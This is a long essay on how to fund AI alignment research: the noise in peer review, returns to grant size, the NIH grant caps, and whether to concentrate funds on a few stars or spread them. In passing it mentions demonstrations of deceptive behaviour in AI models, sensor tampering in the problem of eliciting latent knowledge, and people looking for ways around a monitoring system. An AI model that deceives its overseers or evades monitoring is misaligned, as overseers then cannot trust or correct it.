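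The ranking of applicants just below the top depends heavily on who reviews them. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an Australian study that simulated different draws of reviewers for 2,705 applications. Of the 620 that won funding, 59% would sometimes have lost with other reviewers, and only 9% of all applications won in every draw. Wang also reports that when stimulus money let the NIH's heart institute fund 165 projects that had missed the cut-off, those projects produced about as many citations per dollar as 458 that had met it.

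Averaging several reviewers' scores helps. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites a study of nine US National Science Foundation programmes in which agreement between reviewers of the same proposal was 0.18 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. At 0.3, one reviewer's score correlates about 0.55 with the verdict of a very large panel, and the average of four reviewers' scores correlates about 0.8, though the large panel can also be wrong.

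Studies of funded grants have the same range-restriction problem as the MATS data, and two recent projects try to get around it. In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) studied 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, and corrected statistically for having results only from winners. To gauge expertise, they used a language model to measure how close each proposal was to the reviewer's own publications. Overall, scores predicted results weakly or not at all. But when the reviewer was an expert on the topic, a score worse by one fifth of the scale was associated with 63% fewer citations. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* predicted results no better than others.

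The experts were most accurate about the proposals they disliked and made their largest errors on the ones they liked best. A funder that wants to concentrate its money would be relying on that enthusiasm. The foundation had not assigned reviewers at random, so experts may have received proposals that were easier to judge. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025) registers a randomised trial to test this.

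Wang's own study avoids the problem by using rejected papers, which can still appear elsewhere and collect citations. It covers 10,625 submissions that the machine-learning conference ICLR turned down between 2017 and 2024. Wang asked which of them the conference should have accepted with a few more places. The rejected papers with the highest average scores, up to a tenth of the number already accepted, ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than papers drawn at random. Papers chosen because one reviewer was unusually enthusiastic did no better than the random draw.

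The second result matters for small funders, where a single grantmaker may back an applicant whom colleagues doubt. Wang's evidence gives little support for doing so, but it is about average citations, so lone supporters could still be better at spotting the rare paper that changes a field. The data are also incomplete, because Wang found no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers.

### What predicts better than an application

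Past research is probably the best predictor of future research. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (2022) found that better review scores for Hungarian basic-research grants were associated with only slightly more output. But the number of papers applicants had published each year in the top quarter of journals correlated 0.63 to 0.79 with their later output. Correlations were similar for applicants who did not win a grant, so the money can't explain them. However, this comparison favors track records, because past papers predict later papers better than they predict discoveries.

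The model that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to physicists gives an idea of how long a track record has to be. In that model, the average of the log citations of *n* papers explains

0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/*n*)

of the variance in log *Q*, the lasting difference between scientists. One paper explains 18%, five explain 53% and twenty explain 82%. If alignment is similar, a funder can judge an established researcher quite well, but knows little about someone with a single paper. Even these figures assume that the papers have had ten years to collect citations.

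MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that, when choosing alignment researchers, they relied most on having worked with a candidate themselves or on a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they trusted. They gave this more weight than credentials, interviews or publications. One complained that every professor calls their students brilliant. These are employers' beliefs about what predicts good work, and they are hard to test because employers rarely find out how the people they turned down would have done.

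The selection data allow a partial test of references. Fellows in cohort 9 with a referee from an AI safety organisation received an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the others. Once the MATS analysis accounted for the application reviewers' scores, the type of referee did not help predict ratings. However, the data record only where the referee worked, whereas the hiring managers value what a trusted referee says about the candidate.

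Work tests take less time than a collaboration. In 2026, 393 applicants to MATS took a test of research taste, in which they assessed a hypothetical research direction. Mentors ranked 47% of those who exceeded expectations on the test and 12% of those who fell below them. Overall, the test predicted mentors' choices about as well as the application score did, and the two scores were almost unrelated, so using both should work better than using either alone. But the analysis measures only whom the mentors wanted, and mentors who chose to use the test may have followed its results.

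The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda runs a separate selection process for MATS. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an admissions process that relied heavily on a work task and had no interviews. In 2026, 14 people in one of his training groups had failed the general screen, and mentors later ranked eight of them, mostly through his process. The screen had nearly excluded people whom a mentor wanted after a closer look.

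### Small grants as tests

A funder that can't tell candidates apart can give many of them small grants, then give large grants to those whose work looks best. Suppose a hundred candidates look the same, σ is 1.5 and the funder has $10 million. It can give everyone $100,000 at once, or give everyone $50,000 and later divide the remaining $5 million among the ten whose work looks best. One unit in the table is what an average candidate produces with $100,000.

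| Plan | Output in step with money | Output as the square root of money |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 to each | 100 units | 100 units |
| Two stages, with a trial that correlates 0.5 with quality | 199 units | 119 units |
| Two stages, with a trial that reveals nothing | 100 units | 87 units |

Under the square-root rule, the trial is worth running if its results have a correlation of at least 0.24 with quality. That is a modest requirement, and the two-stage plan risks losing 13 units to gain 19 or more. The table leaves out the staff time to assess everyone twice and the months that the best researchers spend on a small budget.

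Equal first grants also make a funder less likely to mistake the effect of earlier funding for ability. *Supporting grant reviewers through the scientometric ranking of applicants* describes a study of 260 early-career applicants in the social sciences. About ten years later, the winners had done no better research than the best of the rejected applicants, but the winners' careers had gone much better. Mentors and institutions would still affect the results if everyone started with the same grant.

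Some employers MATS interviewed said that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Short trials also reward quick, visible results, so they may be worst at finding people whose ideas are unusual or take a long time to develop.

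The MATS fellowship works partly like a staged grant. Fellows in the 2026 programme get a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing power for 12 weeks, and MATS says about 75% continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. This is a weak filter. With a σ of 1.5 and a trial that correlates 0.5 with quality, keeping the best three-quarters raises average quality by only 23%, while keeping the best tenth roughly triples it. But the extension is also meant to let fellows finish their projects, so a low cut-off may be sensible.

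*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) is an outside evaluation of 23 early, small grants, based on public information about what grantees did in the two or more years after their award. Six grants had gone better than expected, five about as expected and three less well than hoped. Three had failed, and six received none of these ratings. The six best performers had received about $30,000 each, and the three failures about $37,000. The fund had not given more money to the people who would do best, though with so few grants and a single evaluator, the difference could easily be chance.

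## Does extra money for a leading researcher keep paying off?

Extra money usually helps a leading researcher produce more, but most studies find that output grows more slowly than the budget. She can hire assistants and buy equipment, but her own time is limited, and she has probably already started on her best ideas. If she has 1,000 hours a year for supervision, five assistants would each get about four hours a week, while twenty would each get about one. The extra fifteen would still do useful work, but some would spend weeks on a mistake she could have caught in an afternoon.

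### How fast output grows with money

Economists often describe this relationship with a power of funding:

output = *A* × *F*^α

Here *F* is funding, *A* is what the researcher produces with one unit of funding, and α is roughly the percentage by which output grows when funding grows by 1%. If α is 1, doubling the funding doubles the output, and if α is below 1, returns diminish. The square-root rule in the earlier examples has an α of 0.5.

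α also links average value to marginal value, because under this formula the next dollar achieves α times as much as the average dollar so far. If α is 0.3 and a researcher has produced 10 units per $100,000 on a large budget, another $100,000 will add only about 3.

The table's last column shows how many times better than the average candidate someone must be for one $10 million grant to match a hundred grants of $100,000.

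| α | Output after doubling the money | Output with a hundred times the money | How much better the single grantee must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 times | 3 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 32 times | 3 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 100 times | no better |

Physicists in the top 1% receive about seven times as many citations as the average physicist. If alignment researchers differed by that much and a funder could identify the best one with certainty, the single grant would be the better choice only if α were above about 0.57.

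α can be below 1 because a leader's attention is limited, even if no money is wasted. Suppose output depends on both money and a leader's attention, and that doubling both would double output. Doubling the money alone then less than doubles output, because the same attention has to cover twice as much work. An organisation that can hire a second leader as good as the first can double both, so its α may be close to 1 even if each leader's is not.

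### Studies of grant size

*Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) estimated α for 374 Canadian biologists and chemists. It compared each researcher's 2002–2006 grants from Canada's natural sciences council with the number of papers they published in 2003–2006 and the citations those papers later received. For papers, α was 0.39 in ecology and evolution, 0.40 in animal biology and 0.84 in chemistry. For citations, it was 0.73, 0.76 and 1.14 respectively, and none of these was statistically distinguishable from 1. The study therefore gives good evidence of diminishing returns in papers, at least in biology, but much weaker evidence of them in citations.

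Fortin and Currie also compared one researcher on a double grant with two researchers on average grants. The double-grant researcher's best paper should receive 58% more citations than the best paper by either of the other two alone, but 14% fewer than the more cited of their two best papers, because funding two people gives a funder two chances at a highly cited paper. The pair's advantage shrinks if the funder knows beforehand which of the two is better.

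*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) is a much larger study, covering 12,720 researchers in Quebec, their grants from 1998 to 2012 and their papers from 2000 to 2013. For the number of papers, α was between 0.19 and 0.32, depending on the field. These values are sensitive to statistical outliers, and removing them raised α to 0.40 in health, 0.64 in the social sciences and 0.92 in natural sciences and engineering. The low values also depend on how the analysis treated people with no grants, about a fifth of the full data, because zero has no logarithm.

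The outliers included the 20 best-funded people in each field. In natural sciences and engineering, they received 40 times as much money as their colleagues and published five times as many papers, for an α of about 0.44. In health, the ratios were 27 for money and six for papers (0.54), and in the social sciences they were 32 and 19 (0.85). Mongeon and colleagues found that most of these people were older researchers with important administrative jobs, including many deans and heads of department. They suggest that some had lent their reputation to applications while their co-applicants spent the money and did the research. If so, these figures partly reflect how universities apply for grants and are weaker evidence of what a leading scientist can do with money.

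*The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino, 2023) looked for new ideas instead of citations. It counted how often the holders of 182,810 grants in biology and medicine used keywords that were about to spread quickly through the literature. People with larger grants used more of these keywords, but grants of under ¥5 million in total (about $45,000 at ¥110 to the dollar) produced the most per yen. However, the method favours small grants because it credits a grant with everything its holder published in the next six years, including work that would have appeared without the money. It also counts only the lead investigator's papers, although large grants often support other researchers who publish separately.

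The studies with the most influence on policy come from the NIH. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* (Wahls, 2018) reports that a first standard grant of $200,000 a year leads to about five papers, while a third grant to the same person adds about one. This corresponds to an α of about 0.36. Another NIH analysis, which adjusted citations for field and age, found that an extra dollar achieved most when an investigator had about $400,000 a year, including overheads. At either $200,000 or $800,000, it achieved only 25% to 40% as much.

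A constant α below 1 can't produce such a peak, because the first dollar would always achieve the most. The NIH results suggest that returns increase at first, perhaps because a laboratory needs a minimum number of people, and then diminish. So a funder can also spread its money too thinly. Wahls, who wants the NIH to limit how much each investigator receives, also proposes a minimum of $200,000 a year.

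Most studies in the wider literature find that returns diminish. For *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (2019), Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen screened 3,567 articles and reviewed 92, of which 24 had data on grant size and performance. Most of the 24 found flat or diminishing returns above some threshold, which varied by field and country. Nearly half of the 92 dealt with medical science, and more than half with the United States or Canada. The review also lists arguments for large grants, including easier recruitment, less administration and stable, flexible funding.

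### The NIH's attempts to limit concentration

In May 2017 the NIH announced that no investigator could hold more than the equivalent of three standard grants. It dropped the plan a month later after protests from prominent scientists. Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* recalls that one Harvard researcher compared leading scientists with the quarterback Tom Brady, whom any team would always want on the field. But the cap would still have allowed each of them three grants, so the dispute was about the value of a fourth.

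According to Kwon's *Proposed NIH Grant Cap Criticized*, the NIH abandoned its proposed grant cap and planned instead to set aside $1.1 billion over five years for early- and mid-career investigators who had narrowly missed funding. The cap would not have affected many of the best-funded laboratories, because it counted grants instead of dollars. Wahls calculates that only about one in five investigators receiving more than $1 million a year held more than three grants.

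The NIH revived the idea in June 2026. In its *Request for Information* (2026), it asked whether to cap the number of projects one person can lead at two, three or four. A cap of three would affect the 3.6% of investigators who lead four or more, and would free about $2 billion for 3,020 other grants. A cap of two would free $3.5 billion for 5,230. *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) reports nearly 3,300 responses, of which 40% opposed the cap, 27% supported it and 32% were mixed. About 750 asked for a limit on dollars instead. People on both sides warned that investigators might hand formal leadership to a colleague while keeping control of the work. The NIH has not yet announced a decision.

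Good Science Project shares the NIH's aim of supporting more researchers but objects that the studies behind the proposal show only correlations, and that papers and citations are poor measures of progress against disease. It suggests an experiment in which the NIH would randomly assign grant proposals to two tracks, one of which would favour new investigators and those with a single grant.

### How much of the difference does money cause?

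Without such an experiment, it is hard to separate the effect of money from the differences between the people who get it. Funders try to give larger grants to better researchers, who would probably have published more anyway. This makes α look higher than it is. Other problems make it look lower. Some research costs more per paper for reasons unrelated to who does it, and a grant may support people other than its named investigator.

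Comparing the same researchers over time controls for lasting differences between them. When Fortin and Currie did this, researchers whose grants had grown from one four-year period to the next did not, on average, increase their output. Researchers' achievements in the first period predicted their achievements in the second much better than the change in funding did. But Fortin and Currie measured the second period's papers with only a one-year lag behind the grants, so they would have missed any benefit that took longer to appear.

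*Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* also corrects statistically for how funders choose grantees and for which papers belong to which grant. For the number of papers from a particular grant, α was 0.43 when the researcher's other funding stayed the same. When the other grants grew, that grant produced fewer papers, with an exponent of −0.19, as one would expect if projects compete for the researcher's attention. For all of a researcher's funding together, α was 0.33 for the number of papers and −0.11 for their quality, so doubling the money would yield about 26% more papers, with quality about 7% lower.

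| Source of the estimate | Researchers | α for the number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fortin and Currie | Canadian biologists and chemists | 0.39 to 0.84 |
| Mongeon and colleagues, full data | Quebec academics | 0.19 to 0.32 |
| Mongeon and colleagues, without outliers | Quebec academics | 0.40 to 0.92 |
| Calculated from the third grant in Wahls | NIH investigators | 0.36 |
| *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* | Grant holders, corrected for selection | 0.33 |

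The estimates fall on both sides of 0.57, the break-even value for the physicists. The only one that corrects for selection is well below it, but all three of Fortin and Currie's estimates for citations are above it, and citations are probably closer than paper counts to what a funder wants. None of these studies tested anything like a jump from $100,000 to $10 million for the same person, so they are better evidence about smaller increases, such as doubling a grant.

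### Long support for selected people

The best evidence for generous support comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder that supports selected biologists for years and lets them choose their own projects. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared these biologists with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants, which have shorter review cycles, define the expected results in advance and are hard to renew after a failure.

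"Incentives and Creativity: Evidence from the Academic Life Sciences" compares how the output of Howard Hughes investigators and NIH-funded scientists changed after the investigators were appointed, giving more weight to NIH-funded scientists with similar records to the investigators. Appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also moved into new lines of research.

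The comparison can't show which part of the programme made the difference, because the investigators received more freedom, longer support, generous budgets and a prestigious title all at once. Azoulay told MIT News that researchers need long horizons and confidence that nobody will punish an early failure, which is an argument about the terms of a grant more than its size. The institute may also have recognised people who were about to do their best work, using information that wasn't in their publication records, and weighting by past record can't correct for that.

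Even if the whole effect is real, we can't estimate α from it, because the study did not vary the amount of money while keeping the other terms fixed. A funder with $1 million can give a researcher $500,000 a year for two years or $200,000 a year for five. If security and freedom explain most of the Howard Hughes result, the five-year grant would provide much of the benefit at the same cost, and a funder who spreads money widely could make many such grants.

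### What stars do for other researchers

Besides writing her own papers, a leading scientist can make her co-authors more productive. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) measured this effect using the early and unexpected deaths of 112 eminent life scientists. After a star died, her co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The timing of these deaths had little to do with the co-authors' own careers, so losing the star probably caused the drop. Its size depended more on how close a co-author's research topics were to the star's than on whether the two had worked in the same place.

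If losing a star reduces the output of each of her forty co-authors by 6%, the total loss equals the output of 2.4 average co-authors. This is a good reason to make sure she can stay in research, but a weaker reason to enlarge her grant, because she already helps her co-authors on her present budget, and a larger team of her own may leave her less time for them.

Evidence from Nazi Germany also suggests that working near a star researcher matters less than one might think. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), the economist Fabian Waldinger studied physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany after the government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome colleagues in 1933. Those who lost excellent colleagues in their department did not become less productive than those who lost none. But his *Quality Matters* (2010) found that doctoral students in mathematics had worse careers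 if their departments lost good professors, so stars seem to matter a great deal to the people they train.

Leading researchers can also keep others out of their fields. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

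A star researcher's ideas set the direction of her field, which can help her collaborators and discourage outsiders. Her collaborators get good problems to work on and an audience for their results. An outsider with a different approach has to persuade reviewers who mostly share the star's view, and may prefer to work on something else. A larger grant could strengthen both effects, although these studies measured what happens when a field loses a star, not when her budget changes.

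### Leading groups in alignment

No published study seems to have measured how an alignment group's output changes with its budget, so these results apply only by analogy. The main difference from most of the fields above is that a leading alignment group can spend a large grant on computing power and engineers for experiments on AI models. Computing power needs much less supervision than junior researchers. Some experiments are also impossible below a certain budget, so one large grant may pay for work that ten small ones could not.

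*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* makes a similar argument for supercomputers, telescopes and particle accelerators, but many scientists can share these. A safety funder could buy computing power in bulk and let researchers from many groups apply to use it. The cost of experiments is therefore a reason to pool some of the money, but not necessarily to give it all to one group.

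How much a group gains from more computing power depends on what is holding it back. If it has designed good experiments that it can't afford to run, α may be close to 1 for a while. If its leaders already struggle to read the results of their current experiments, α will be low. Engineers can help by building tools and checking results, but someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running. A funder can get some idea of what is limiting a group by asking what it would do with an extra $1 million and which current projects it has had to delay for lack of money.

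Organisations can also grow by adding leaders, and studies of individual grant holders do not capture this. A group that promotes or hires another strong research lead can start a second team without dividing the first leader's attention. This works only while such people are available, and the limits on mentoring make it hard to train more of them quickly. If the group hires them from other safety organisations, those organisations' losses offset part of its growth.

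Coefficient Giving granted Redwood Research $36 million. McAleese counted ten technical staff at Redwood in 2025. At about $300,000 a year each, they would cost $3 million a year, so the grant could pay for them for twelve years. Redwood will presumably hire more people or spend heavily on computing power instead. The grant's results will depend much more on the value of that expansion than on what the original ten had already done.

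Star researchers may affect outsiders more in alignment than in biology, because the field is small and its employers and funders rely heavily on endorsements from colleagues they trust. The leaders of a well-funded group may therefore influence who else gets a job or a grant. A funder can limit this risk by consulting people outside the group when it assesses researchers who disagree with the group's approach.

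## Does alignment need a few breakthroughs or many contributions?

Alignment probably needs both a few breakthroughs and many contributions. One good idea can give the whole field a better way to train AI systems, but many people have to test and adapt it before anyone can rely on it. Even funders who care only about breakthroughs may do best by making many grants, because they rarely know where the next breakthrough will come from.

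### Three ways that results combine

In the earlier examples, a group's output was the sum of what each researcher produced. But Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that what a group achieves can also depend on its smallest or largest contribution.

Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, illustrate this with a medieval city. If each family guards a stretch of the wall during a siege, the city's safety depends on the laziest family, which makes defense a weak-link problem. If the dispute is settled by single combat, only the city's best knight matters, which makes it a strong-link problem. In a war of attrition, the outcome depends on everyone's combined efforts.

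Suppose four projects produce 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of progress. The table shows what three possible grants would achieve under each rule.

| What the grant does | Results add up | Best result decides | Worst result decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 16 | 10 | 1 |
| Improves the best project by 2 | 18 | 12 | 1 |
| Improves the worst project by 2 | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Starts a fifth project that produces 2 | 18 | 10 | 1 |

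Adding people can make a weak-link problem worse. Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that a system becomes more reliable as people join if reliability depends on their combined effort, but less reliable if it depends on the weakest effort, because any newcomer may be the most careless person yet. Anderson and Moore conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, but more competent, programmers. By the same reasoning, a small, careful team should build the monitoring system for a powerful AI model, while hundreds of people could usefully look for ways around it.

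Varian finds that when the outcome depends on the single best effort, only the person who can work at the lowest cost should do so. This would favor a single large grant if funders knew what each person's effort would achieve, as everyone does in his model. If nobody knows, a second or even a twentieth attempt can be worth paying for.

Science as a whole looks mostly like a strong-link problem, because good theories survive and bad ones, such as phlogiston, eventually disappear. This is an argument against strict screening, since reviewers who keep out bad projects also tend to reject unusual ones. But bad research can do lasting harm, as Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism did. Doctors who choose drugs based on published trials also need the ordinary trial to be sound.

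Alignment includes problems of all three kinds. Finding a training method that works on systems more capable than people is a strong-link problem, because others can copy the method once someone finds it. Getting companies to adopt it is a weak-link problem if one careless company could cause a catastrophe. Testing is closer to additive, since each new test may reveal a flaw that the others missed.

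### The case for a few exceptional researchers

The strongest recent case for concentrating funding on a few researchers is John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks most of his colleagues work on problems that are easy to make progress on and neglect the ones that will decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

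His main explanation is selection. He imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months' support from a programme such as MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance.

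In Wentworth's example, Bob works on debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has achieved nothing that matters, but funders can see his results, whereas his effect on humanity's survival is very hard to measure. When this happens across the field, most of the researchers who remain are like Bob.

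Wentworth adds that newcomers often turn away from a hard problem within seconds of seeing it, then find reasons why an easier one is useful. Similarly, a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI quickly will prefer whichever theory of safety seems to allow it.

If he is right, small grants used as tests could make matters worse. In the earlier two-stage example, an uninformative trial reduced the funder's output by 13% under the square-root rule. If trial results were slightly misleading, with a correlation of −0.25 with true quality, the loss would rise to 21%. A funder could instead support promising young researchers for up to three years without asking for a plan or early results. This would give Alice more time, but she might spend it without a mentor or useful feedback.

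Wentworth's own remedy is to recruit different people. He blames the field's reliance on student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. These clubs attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, but he thinks progress on the core problems takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. He doesn't think the qualification itself matters, and he has only an undergraduate degree. But he has tried training people and found no substitute for years of technical study. He would also like the new recruits to form a community largely separate from the existing field.

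Wentworth's argument supports high standards, but not necessarily one enormous grant. He says that a decent number of people can make headway on the core problems, and points to the participants in ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. A funder who agreed might support thirty such people equally. Wentworth also treats alignment as both a strong-link problem, because only the best researchers matter, and a weak-link problem, because the hardest unsolved problem decides the outcome.

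Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more pessimistic. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that most people in the field choose problems where they can appear to succeed, and that the field could not recognise real progress if it happened. He therefore expects that giving the field a billion dollars would produce "mostly noise".

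Yudkowsky also doubts that funders could solve the problem by paying geniuses from other fields $5 million each. Such people have proved themselves in fields with quick, clear feedback and may do worse without it. This is a partial argument against Wentworth's plan to recruit physicists, although Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people who are interested and have done the reading are more likely than others to contribute.

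Yudkowsky has a little more hope for a credible promise to pay large sums for good work after it appears, separate from grants to people who might produce some. Anyone can try for such a prize and only a few people win it, so the funder doesn't have to predict who will succeed. But someone must still recognise good work, and Yudkowsky says funders can't do that without his help. Researchers also need money to live on while they try.

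### Is the easier work really useless?

In his essay, Wentworth assumes that most alignment research misses the point, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. Many people in the field disagree. One reader thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked useful for the central problem.

Another reader, an organiser in France, had already tried to recruit on ability alone. The organiser had run a symposium on corrigibility (making AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off) and had sought out International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and students from the École normale supérieure, but these recruits did not stay in the field. The people who stayed were highly motivated, had read the field's basic texts, reasoned carefully and shared their work online. The organiser gave no numbers, and the recruits were much younger than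 a physics postdoc. The experience is evidence against selecting for raw intelligence, but it hardly tests Wentworth's claim about years of technical study.

One later reviewer of Wentworth's essay thought much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for tractable problems, and agreed that in many fields most work is poor and a few people do good work anyway. Another found Wentworth's account of the field insightful, but thought people with good research taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the main problem.

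Suppose solving a central problem is worth 1,000 units, and a grant raises the chance of solving it by one in ten thousand. The grant is worth 0.1 units. An easier project with a 50% chance of producing 2 units is worth 1 unit, ten times as much. The two sides differ over whether the easier project has that value on its own. If a catastrophe is certain until someone solves the central problem, the easier project is worth something only if it helps to solve it.

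Work on easier problems may well help. Even one researcher who shares much of Wentworth's view expects the field to eventually solve the real problems this way, but thinks this would take far too long. So the disagreement is partly about how much time is left.

A more moderate argument for theoretical work is that an extra researcher would add more there than in practical alignment research, because so few people work on theory. Someone can accept this and still believe that practical research is useful. The argument would justify giving theorists the next grant without cutting off the people who do experiments.

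### Hits and independent bets

Coefficient Giving calls its approach hits-based giving. It judges grants by expected value, the size of each possible result multiplied by its probability. For example, *Hits-Based Giving* counts a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths as equal to one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. When it first described the idea in 2016, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was open to supporting work that was more than 90% likely to fail. It compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures.

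In hits-based giving, a funder usually has to make many grants to get one hit. If each grant has a 10% chance of success and their results are independent, ten grants still have a 35% chance of producing no successes. People often take hits-based giving as an argument for backing a few stars, and some hits do come from backing stars. Coefficient Giving began supporting David Baker's protein-design laboratory in 2017, when he was already a leader in the field, and he won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

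The approach doesn't fully answer Wentworth's complaint either. Coefficient looks for people with strong track records and tries to fund only those with clear goals and legible outputs, but Alice had no track record or outputs.

Suppose that a funder can spend the same money on one project with a 10% chance of solving a problem or on twenty projects with a 1% chance each. If the twenty are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

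1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The twenty long shots beat the single strong bet, and eleven would be enough. But the projects may all depend on the same assumption, for example that human judges can tell which of two AI systems is being honest. If that assumption is false, they all fail. The next table keeps each project's overall chance of success at 1% and varies the chance that the shared assumption is true.

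| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Each project's chance if it is true | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| No shared assumption | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 2% | 17% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 2% | 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% |

The twenty projects beat the single one only if the shared assumption has at least a 12% chance of being true. The expected number of successes is 0.2 in every row, so the shared assumption makes no difference to a funder who values each success equally. It matters to a funder who needs only one success, because any further successes add nothing.

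A similar calculation suggests how to divide grants among research directions when only the best result in each direction counts. Suppose that results within a direction follow an exponential distribution, a curve with a moderately long tail, and average *v* units. The expected best result from *n* grants is

*v* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

The *n*th grant therefore adds *v*/*n*. The expected best result is 2.9*v* from ten grants and only 5.2*v* from a hundred. The funder gets the most from its money when the last grant in each direction adds the same amount, so each direction's share of the grants should be roughly proportional to its *v*. If three directions average 5, 3 and 2 units, a hundred grants should be split 50, 30 and 20. A funder who counted the sum of all results, instead of the best result in each direction, would put all hundred into the first direction.

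The number of grantees is a poor guide to how many different ideas a funder is backing. A hundred graduates of the same training programme may share their mentors' assumptions, while one large organisation can pursue several unrelated ideas. A funder can test how varied its projects are by asking whether any single discovery would make most of them worthless.

### Many imperfect protections

Many researchers no longer expect a single solution to alignment and want several layers of protection, so that one can hold when another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they always coincide.

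Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three techniques that are cheap to add to current models turned out to share almost all their weaknesses:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer;
- a version of RLHF in which another AI system supplies the feedback;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.

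All three work badly, for instance, if checking an answer is no easier than producing one. Debate and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly, complement each other much better. Both clearly fail in only one condition, when a model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way. These are the authors' tentative judgements, not experimental results.

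If alignment techniques can be combined so that harm occurs only when all of them fail, a funder should sometimes prefer a less reliable technique. Suppose the current method fails in 10% of cases. Adding a new method that fails in only 5%, all of them cases where the current one also fails, would leave 5% of cases where both fail. Adding a cruder method that fails in 30% of cases, independently of the current one, would leave 3%. This favours spreading money across different kinds of research, but gives little reason to fund another variation on RLHF.

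Some layers don't require alignment breakthroughs. The French organiser's list of the most productive recent work on AI risk consisted of California's proposed safety bill SB 1047, a short public statement on extinction risk, the safety commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and demonstrations of deceptive behaviour in AI models. None of this work needed a physicist's training. Wentworth could reply that laws and demonstrations mainly give people more time to work out how to align AI systems, which someone still has to do.

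### Who starts research agendas and who develops them

For the MATS fellowship, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior people in AI safety in 2024 and divided researchers into three types. Connectors link theory with experiments and start new lines of research. One of their examples is Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and debate. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez, run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Amplifiers have enough technical knowledge to do research but are most useful managing people and projects or communicating results. Experienced researchers often combine these roles.

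The interviewees mostly wanted to hire Iterators.

| Where the work happens | Greatest need | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

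Low demand for Connectors doesn't show that they matter less. As yams and colleagues note, most small organisations exist to pursue one Connector's vision, so they need people to carry it out and have little use for a second founder. But a funder can pay another Connector to start a rival agenda elsewhere.

Connectors are also the riskiest type to fund. Experienced ones can change the direction of the field, but inexperienced ones tend to contribute little. The interviewees thought the most reliable way to recognise a good Connector was to have several experts talk with the person over a period of weeks. Iterators are easier to spot from their past work, and can be useful even as beginners. A funder who supports many newcomers can therefore expect steadier results from Iterators than from Connectors, who will mostly fail but occasionally have a large success.

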